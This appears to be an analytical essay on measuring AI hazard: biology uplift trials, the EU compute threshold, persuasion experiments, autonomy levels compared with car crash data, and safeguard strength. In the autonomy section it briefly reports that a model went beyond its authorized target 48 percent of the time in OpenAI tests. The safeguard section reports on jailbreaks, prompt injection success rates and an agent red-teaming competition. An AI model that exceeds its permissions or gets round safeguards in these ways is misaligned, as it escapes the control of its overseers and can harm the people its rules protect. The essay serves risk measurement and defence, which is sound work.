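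On logarithmic axes, this relationship has a slope of about 0.5 to 0.6, so a tenfold increase in laboratory success goes with roughly a fourfold increase in the risk. But before the forecasters knew the trial's results, a quarter of them put the risk at or below 0.005 percent and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold range. As in the cyber model, this range reflects disagreement about an average rather than variation in outcomes.

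The same people had been too optimistic about AI in the laboratory. Their median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The virologists among them expected 30 and 40 percent. Knowing the subject evidently isn't enough to predict a success rate from a benchmark score, so any model that relies on experts for that step may be inaccurate.

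### Newer models

No laboratory trial with newer models appears to have finished. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025 and handle poorly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. Parry and colleagues report a more cautious median forecast of 7 percent for the AI group if someone repeated the trial in 2026.

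The closest thing to a comparison across scores is a trial of written virology work in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's evaluations, participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent. Participants made fewer errors with the higher-scoring model, as an analyst would hope, but a straight line fits any two points exactly, leaving no scatter from which to estimate β.

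Participants who used a third model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those who used its successor, Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.5 also had a lower virology score, the score would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. It is impossible to tell from averages alone whether the difference in errors came from the models or from the people who happened to use them.

Developers are already making decisions without this evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known biological weapons. The review asks the company to run larger evaluations with human participants. Benchmarks may also be getting less useful for telling the newest models apart. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model was highly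 capable in biology, but that its results showed mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up.

### A trial that could test a score

To test a score, researchers would need to assign each participant to one model, chosen at random from several with widely spaced scores. Everyone would do the same tasks in the same weeks, with the same training and the same safeguards, and one group would have only the internet. The results could then fit a line such as

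y_ij = a + b s_j + u_j + e_ij

Here y_ij is how far person i gets with model j, and s_j is the model's score. u_j is the amount by which everyone using model j does better or worse than its score predicts, and e_ij is the remaining difference between people. An efficient score would leave both u_j and e_ij small. If u_j is large, the score is a poor summary of the model. A better benchmark won't reduce a large e_ij, because it comes from differences between users.

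Adding participants reduces the effect of e_ij on the estimated slope, but reducing the effect of u_j requires more models. In a hypothetical example, 20 people use each of six models, and the standard deviations of u_j and e_ij are 0.3 and 1. Raising the number of people per model from 20 to 100 would shrink the slope's standard error by about 15 percent and require 600 people in total. Doubling the number of models instead, with the same spread of scores, would shrink it by 29 percent and require only 240 people.

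Testing for sufficiency would require users with different levels of skill. Researchers could recruit both beginners and people with some training, assign people from each group to every model, and check whether skill still predicts progress among people using models with the same benchmark score. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* did something similar for hacking, with 157 participants in different skill tiers. If each person also did a written version of the task, the trial could show directly whether the benchmark score predicts the written result but not the physical one.

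The choice of tasks matters as much as the number of people. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that AI has room to raise the success rate. The core sequence met that condition but was uninformative because almost nobody could complete it with AI either. A trial would need about 400 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success if 6.6 percent succeed without AI, but only about 140 if 55 percent do.

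Counting completed steps would help, because it gives every participant a result. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest splitting the work into parts that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one. In the laboratory trial, nobody could start virus production without first succeeding at cell culture, so the people who attempted virus production were a selected group. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such trials should aim for detailed description instead of statistical significance, because people and settings vary too much. That makes sense for a pilot with ten people, but description alone cannot be used to estimate β or test for sufficiency.

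The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to the METR post, whose author helped run it. Most of that cost was fixed, and the author says adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. But if the 77 people in the AI group had been split among six models, each would have had only about 13 users.

The post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, since four new frontier models came out during the first trial. A series of trials could provide the range of scores that a single trial lacks. Each round would have to include at least one model from the previous round, so that researchers could tell whether results changed because of the models or the participants.

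## Training compute and political persuasion

European law already uses training compute to sort AI models by risk. Researchers have also compared training compute with a human outcome, political persuasion, across many models. Nobody has yet made such a comparison between biology scores and a human outcome.

### The EU threshold

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to significantly affect the whole EU market. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

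Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with this year's amendments marked, sets out the duties that follow. Developers must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

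The Commission can place a model below the 10²⁵ threshold in the systemic-risk class if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

It has not yet done so. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force in September. The amendments of July 2026 postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems, but the National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. Enforcement began on August 2, and the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

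In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

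### A number known before release

The main appeal of training compute is its hazard computability. A developer can estimate it before training starts, using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little below the EU threshold. AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* notes that developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that they will, a rule that makes use of such early estimates. Developers can't get as much warning from a benchmark score because they need a model to test.

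*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that training compute is easy to quantify and detect, that only a few companies make the necessary chips, and that a model's error in predicting text falls predictably as compute rises. A model's training compute also stays the same when other models come out, unlike its score on Epoch AI's index.

Outsiders often have to estimate training compute because many developers don't publish the figures. Like a capability index, it also gives only part of a hazard curve, because it leaves out how people use the models.

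### An experiment with 76,977 people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI models change people's political opinions. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults either talked with one of 19 models or were in a control group. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues.

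Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, had a conversation of two to ten turns, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between people whom a model tried to persuade and people who had no persuasive conversation. One month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The models' training compute ranged from 7 × 10²¹ to about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Hackenburg and colleagues gave ten of the open models the same basic training in conversation, which they call chat-tuning. The other models came with their developers' own post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, to shape how it behaves.

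Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in persuasion (95 percent interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was 1.83 points for the chat-tuned models alone, but only 0.32 points for models post-trained by their developers (interval −1.18 to 1.85), so the results for these models are not clear evidence that more compute makes a model more persuasive.

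### The spread at similar compute

In the supplement to the journal version, Hackenburg and colleagues list each model's effect, which is enough to estimate residual scatter. They did not calculate the scatter themselves or describe their results in terms of efficiency and sufficiency. The last column below comes from fitting a straight line to each group, after averaging the results for models that appeared in more than one experiment.

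| Models | Published gain per tenfold compute | Residual scatter around a plain line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 chat-tuned | 1.83 points | 0.8 points |
| 7 with developers' post-training | 0.32 points | 1.4 points |
| All 17 | 1.59 points | 1.3 points |

Each model's effect is an average over many people, so this scatter is between models and excludes differences between users. About half a percentage point of it is sampling error. The scatter is measured in percentage points, so it can't be compared directly with a building's β.

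Dividing the scatter by the slope of the same line expresses it as a difference in compute. The scatter is equivalent to about a 2.5-fold difference for the chat-tuned models and nearly a 60-fold difference for the models with developers' post-training, though the second figure is very rough because it comes from only seven models. Training compute is therefore a fairly efficient measure for models that researchers have prepared in the same way, but much less efficient for the kind of model people use.

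Models prepared in the same way still differ in their persuasive effects. Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5-32B took almost the same compute to train, but their effects were 5.2 and 7.4 points. Llama is the smaller model and was trained on almost four times as much text. Training compute depends on model size multiplied by the amount of text, so a small model trained on more text can have the same compute as a larger model trained on less.

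A straight line may also be the wrong damage model. Among the chat-tuned models, going from Llama 3 70B to the 405B version took nearly six times the compute but added only about 0.8 points, while the published slope implies 1.4. Hackenburg and colleagues tried a flexible curve, which fitted the chat-tuned models slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant and they kept the line.

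### Post-training at the same compute

If training compute were sufficient, two models with the same compute would be equally persuasive on average, whatever their post-training. Three comparisons suggest otherwise.

| Base model | Training compute | Persuasive effect | Effect with different post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 × 10²³ | About 6 points | About 9 points, with a reward model |
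| Qwen1.5-72B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 points, chat-tuned | 8.7 points, with its developer's post-training |
| GPT-4o | About 4 × 10²⁵ | 8.6 points, August 2024 version | 11.8 points, March 2025 version |

Hackenburg and colleagues emphasize the comparison between two versions of GPT-4o. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct test across all the conditions of the third experiment. Their fitted line predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from training a model with 100 times the compute of the largest ones then available. They conclude that post-training can easily outweigh scale. However, the comparison assumes that the two versions used equal compute, and OpenAI has not published the figures.

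The Qwen pair is better evidence on this point because both versions start from the same published base model. The 2.4-point gap between them is about three standard errors, and counting post-training compute would probably not explain it. *Article 51* counts all training compute, while Hackenburg and colleagues count only the first stage, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent as much compute as that stage.

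The Llama result needs more caution because it relied on a reward model, a second AI model that scores at least 12 possible replies at each turn and picks the one predicted to be most persuasive. Across the two open models tested, this added 2.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people with limited computing resources could use the method to make a small model highly persuasive. The experiment doesn't show what they could do with small models alone, because its reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which was trained with compute well above the EU threshold.

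The usual residual test would have missed the effect of post-training. When one line is fitted to all 17 models, the residuals of models with developers' post-training are on average only 0.8 points higher than those of the chat-tuned models (p ≈ 0.2). Developers' post-training is more common in larger models, as tools were in the invented example, so the slope of the line includes part of the post-training effect. The matched pairs show the effect because they hold compute fixed.

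How people use a model also affects how persuasive it is. Telling the models to argue with facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later found that newer models were more persuasive than elite debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it only tied with coached debaters. Training compute can't explain that drop because the limits applied only during the conversation.

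The number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation may be a better measure for this outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that it explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions, and 75 percent for models with developers' post-training. It is comparable to earthquake shaking recorded at the site, whereas compute describes the source. It is much harder to forecast than compute because it depends on the instructions as well as the model.

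These results measure changes in paid volunteers' survey answers, not harm. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose such long, demanding conversations in ordinary life. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* says there is little evidence so far of large-scale malicious AI persuasion.

### The threshold as a filter

Supporters of a compute threshold can reply that it only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, without picking out too many others. It doesn't need to predict harm or rank the models it selects. Ansari calls such thresholds a useful pre-screen, and the first duty in the EU's list is to evaluate the model, which measures its capabilities directly.

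The persuasion results give this reply some support. Five of the 17 models were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and all five had an effect of at least 8.4 points. Only two of the 12 models below that threshold, GPT-3.5 and the developer's version of Qwen1.5-72B, had effects that large. The three most persuasive models were all above the threshold. So compute can separate strongly persuasive models from weakly persuasive ones reasonably well over a wide range, even though it is a poor guide to differences among the most persuasive.

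Insufficiency is a bigger problem for a filter than random scatter because the models the filter misses share a trait that developers can aim for. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that describes four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a trained model, or use more computing power when the model runs. The Commission can add such models to the systemic-risk class one at a time, but it has to find out about them first.

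### Better algorithms and more computing at run time

A fixed compute threshold also corresponds to more capable models as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations dates from 2023. A developer could now match a model trained with that much compute in 2023 using about 4 × 10²³ operations at the slowest rate, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ at the fastest. The lower figure is far less than the compute used to train the smallest model in the persuasion experiments. The range is too wide for a regulator to use to calculate a new threshold.

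It isn't clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Commission would have to lower it to keep covering models with the same level of capability, but raise it if tens of models pass 10²⁵ and the aim is to examine only the most advanced. Under the Act, changes should make the threshold "reflect the state of the art", which suggests following the most advanced models. A catastrophe model would instead need a measure whose relationship with damage stays the same from year to year.

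The other difficulty is that the threshold does not count computing at run time. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but might take only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or make many attempts. The first model's training compute would be ten times the EU threshold, and the second's would be a tenth of it. The threshold would also not reflect the gains from larger token budgets in AISI's cyber tests.

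*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes adding run-time compute to the measure:

C = w₁ log(training compute) + w₂ log(run-time compute)

The weights w₁ and w₂ would be hard to set. In the persuasion experiments, choosing the best of 12 replies meant generating about 12 times as much text, plus the compute used by the reward model. For the open models, choosing among replies added slightly more persuasion per tenfold increase in compute than extra training did. For models with developers' post-training, choosing among 12 or 20 replies added only 0.6 points on average, or about a quarter as much per tenfold increase. Users also decide how much run-time compute to buy, so neither a regulator nor an insurer could know the combined number before release.

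## Level of autonomy

Users also decide how much an AI system does without asking them. A coding agent can wait for approval before each command or run alone for an hour. An autonomy level grades this independence, on the assumption that a more independent system can do more damage before anyone stops it. Road vehicles have both autonomy levels and crash counts, which makes it possible to test that assumption.

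### Grades based on who decides

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for remotely operated undersea equipment. For AI agents, it adopts a five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role. The 2025 paper illustrates the levels with an agent asked to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy.

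| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches and writes summaries on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share a plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for feedback and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it needs something, such as a password or a sign-off |
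| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

The model, the tools and the computer are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is therefore a design choice, separate from capability. It is also separate from the range of things an agent can affect. An agent that can use only a calculator might run all day without supervision, while one with many tools might ask for approval before every step. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes a system's affordances (what its surroundings let it do) from its permissions (what it is authorized to do).

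The grades are harder to apply than they look in the table. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent at Level 4 may be about as risky as one at Level 5 if the user approves everything without looking. They also propose measuring autonomy by running an agent on test tasks without help, then gradually adding help until it succeeds. An agent that succeeds alone counts as Level 5. But this test measures what the agent can do alone, not what its developer lets it do, so a capable agent designed to ask permission at every step could still be graded Level 5.

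Different scales also use the same words and numbers for different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. In one, Level 2 means the AI acts as a consultant to a person, while in Feng and colleagues' scale, Level 3 means the person acts as a consultant to the AI. An insurer would have to choose one scale and regrade every incident on it.

### What a model can do alone

The best-known measure of what a model can do alone is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. METR then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

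P(success) = σ(c (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, c sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often mistake it for the time a model can run unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

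The latest time horizons are long and uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In November it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in METR's new task set were estimated rather than measured.

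ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower individual models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The measure is therefore better for tracking a trend than for pricing one system.

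Task length also leaves out much of what determines success. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt at every one of those tasks, it would succeed on all of six attempts at a task only 1.6 percent of the time. Most of the difference between tasks must therefore come from something other than their length.

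Results on real work are lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, which suggests a time horizon of a few hours on such tasks rather than a work week. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

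Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same comparison at a success rate of 80 percent, using OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and data from Google. Naam estimates that the horizon inferred from benchmarks is 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The benchmark figures are extrapolations from the Epoch index, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. But an insurer that used a benchmark time horizon as the length of job a client's agent could do would probably greatly overestimate that length.

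### What people let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and about a million tool calls by other companies' agents that use Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message.

Half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of work between a request and the next stop, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then declined somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases. If capability alone determined how long agents ran, turn length should have jumped with each release. Anthropic concludes that people give models less independence than the models could handle.

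Claude Code runs at several levels of autonomy, depending on the user. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had switched from checking each action in advance to watching for trouble. Feng and colleagues' scale has no obvious place for a user who approves nothing but can step in at any moment, because that user is neither an approver nor a mere observer.

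Agents also act more autonomously on harder tasks. Among the other companies' agents, a person was involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. If the complex tasks caused more harm, an analyst who looked only at autonomy would attribute some of the harm that came from the task to the lack of human involvement.

Anthropic had Claude grade groups of similar actions for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Routine checks that a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Hiding code that steals passwords for software services also scored 8.0 for autonomy but 6.0 for risk, so a model can give equally autonomous actions very different risk scores. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Anthropic listed these groups because they were extreme, so they can't be used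 to estimate the residual scatter. It also suspects that many of the riskiest actions were only tests. The risk scores are one model's judgment of what could go wrong and don't measure actual harm.

### Levels and crashes on the road

Cars are the nearest example for counted damage. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system steers or controls the speed, and a Level 2 system does both, but the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and the person must take over when asked. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over, but only within set limits, such as certain streets or weather, and a Level 5 car has no such limits.

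Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve driving automation systems of Level 2 or higher. Its first summaries, in June 2022, covered a little over ten months and listed 392 crashes with Level 2 systems and 130 with more automated ones. Tesla reported 273 of the Level 2 crashes, Honda 90 and Subaru 10.

These counts can't show which level or which maker is more dangerous. NHTSA did not know how many miles each system had driven. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while other makers often learn of a crash only if a customer complains. The reporting rules in the 2021 order also differed by level. Companies had to report a Level 2 crash only if it was fairly serious, for instance if an airbag opened, a car needed towing or someone went to the hospital. For more automated vehicles,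 they had to report minor property damage as well. The response variable therefore counted different kinds of crashes at different levels, and a regression on the raw counts would mix the effect of automation with the effect of the reporting rules.

Studies that use miles driven give a clearer answer. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) compared driverless Level 4 taxis with human drivers in the same areas.

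| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, no driver | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.6 | 2.80 |
| Reported to the police | 2.1 | 4.68 |

The injury figure is based on only about four crashes, so its 95 percent interval is roughly 0.2 to 1.4, still well below the human rate. A follow-up by the same group, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries (interval 39 to 99 percent). Most of these researchers work for Waymo, but the studies passed peer review and use crash reports that the company must file with the government.

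At Level 2, by contrast, most of the apparent safety benefit of Tesla's Autopilot went away when Goodall (2024), in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, adjusted for the type of road and the age of the drivers. Tesla has long published figures in which its cars crash less often per mile with Autopilot on, but drivers use it mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer anyway.

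So damage does not rise with the level. In the best evidence, damage at Level 2 is close to that of ordinary driving, and damage at Level 4 is well below it. This doesn't mean that taking the driver out of a car makes it safer, because Waymo removed the driver only after years of testing, and only on streets it had chosen. Isolating the effect of the level would require taking the driver out of an ordinary Level 2 car, and nobody has run that comparison. The invented example had the same problem when developers gave tools only to their stronger systems.

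Driving conditions still affect risk once the level of autonomy is known. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles in similar circumstances. Automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most situations, but about five times the odds at dawn or dusk and twice the odds while turning. If these results are correct, the same car at the same level has a different relative risk at noon and at sunset, so the level isn't sufficient. The dawn and dusk result is uncertain because few driverless crashes happen in those hours.

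It is still unknown how much of the variation in crash rates is due to road type and operating limits. Separating their effects from the manufacturer's would require crash rates from several companies at the same level of autonomy, on the same roads and under the same reporting rules. The federal crash counts cover several companies but don't include miles driven, and most of the peer-reviewed evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo.

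### Using a grade in a regression

Autonomy levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. A Level 4 system is more autonomous than a Level 2 system, but not necessarily twice as autonomous. An analyst who enters the numbers 1 to 5 into a straight-line fit assumes that every step has the same effect.

Suppose the average log losses at Feng and colleagues' five levels were 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 3.4 and 3.6 (invented numbers), with most of the increase between Levels 3 and 4, when the user stops giving regular feedback. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.74. It overstates the typical loss at Level 3 by a factor of about 2.1 and understates it at Level 4 by a factor of about 1.7, so it understates the gap between the two levels an insurer would most need to tell apart.

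The safer choice is to estimate a separate average for each level:

y = a₁ I₁ + a₂ I₂ + a₃ I₃ + a₄ I₄ + a₅ I₅ + e

Each I is 1 for systems at its level of autonomy and 0 for all others. The efficiency and sufficiency tests still apply. So does the risk sum, but it uses a yearly rate of events at each level instead of a smooth hazard curve.

But the analyst has to estimate five numbers instead of two, which requires enough data on losses at every level. Without a slope, practicality, proficiency and the correction factor based on β/b have no meaning. The analyst also can't extrapolate to a level that has no data, which for software may be the highest one. *Defining AI Agents* notes that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

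A grade also turns all the variation within a level into scatter. Level 2 includes a car that stays in its lane on a highway and one that handles city intersections while its driver watches. Adding levels would reduce this scatter but leave fewer losses in each level.

Measured quantities can have uneven steps as well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An analyst can correct for this with a curve, as Fithian did, because the time horizon, unlike a five-point grade, has values between the steps.

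### From cars to software agents

No public set of incident data appears to sort harm from software agents by their permissions or by how much a person had to approve. Anthropic's study comes closest, estimating that 73 percent of tool calls involved a person in some way and that only 0.8 percent were irreversible, but it doesn't record which calls caused harm. Neither efficiency nor sufficiency can be tested for agents until someone links data on permissions and approval to data on harm.

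Car crash reports are of some help in designing such a record. They show that the reporting threshold must be the same at every level of autonomy, and that counts need a denominator. Miles are an obvious denominator for cars, but for agents it could be tasks, hours or tool calls, and the choice would affect the result. An agent that makes 500 small edits in one job would look very safe per tool call and ordinary per job.

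Agents also differ from cars in other ways. A car's maker largely fixes its level of autonomy, while a user can change an agent's level in the middle of a job with one setting. Attackers can run an agent without any approvals, so some of the most autonomous agents will be used by people who want to do damage. A car can damage only what is around it, while an agent with the right passwords can do damage at many companies at once.

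An agent may also do more than its permissions allow. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond an authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both models had the same stated limits, so a record that listed only permissions would not distinguish them.

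## Safeguard strength

Capability scores, training compute and autonomy levels do not measure whether a model will help someone who wants to do harm. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters and monitors that check what users ask and what the model answers. A jailbreak is any method of getting past these safeguards.

### Hours, dollars and success rates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguard strength by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to get the first system to answer biological misuse requests, using a publicly known weakness. For the second, they needed more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak. AISI has found a universal jailbreak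 for every system it has tested.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures cost instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers ran the same automated attacks against four models. They estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every field. The researchers found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

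The third measure is the share of attempts that succeed. The security company Gray Swan publishes this figure for dozens of models. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attempts to get help with biological weapons succeed 2.9 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent against Gemini 4 Neon.

Small percentages can be misleading because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

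1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 77 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 96 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and a method that failed once will often fail again. But the calculation shows that a per-attempt success rate means little without some idea of how many times attackers will try.

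Developers often report the share of attacks that a model resists, which can hide large differences in failure rates. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 99.99 percent against direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13 percent against attempts hidden in outside material. If these are shares of attacks resisted, the failure rates are 0.01 and 2.87 percent, and the second is nearly 290 times the first. An analyst should therefore work with the logarithm of the failure rate.

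Tests of this kind also wear out. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

A score can also mix safeguard strength with helpfulness. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index is useful to a company choosing a model, but a developer could raise a model's score by making it answer more harmless requests, which would leave the hazard unchanged.

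### The competition against AI agents

The best evidence on how safeguards relate to capability comes from a public competition that Gray Swan ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with AISI as a sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 scenarios. In each scenario, an anonymous model acted as an agent with simulated tools and a set of rules, and participants tried to make it break a particular rule, for instance by revealing someone's private data.

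Participants made about 1.8 million attack attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4 percent, succeeded. The average success rate per session was 12.7 percent. Attacks delivered through material the agent read succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks made directly in conversation. Every model broke its rules repeatedly in every category of behavior.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models broke the rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most models broke them in nearly all scenarios with ten attempts. These rates are higher than a new attacker could expect, because the attacks had already worked on at least one model.

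Models' average vulnerability to the selected attacks was only weakly related to their capability, as measured by GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly less vulnerable, but AISI reports an R² of only 0.097. Attacks succeeded at very different rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, which had similar capabilities, while GPT-4.5 was much more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Letting a model reason for longer before answering made little difference.

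The R² of 0.097 is imprecise. If the comparison covered all 19 models, the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to about 0.45, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Even at the top of that range, capability would explain less than half of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the differences in safeguards to how much effort and money developers put into them, which fits the weak correlation.

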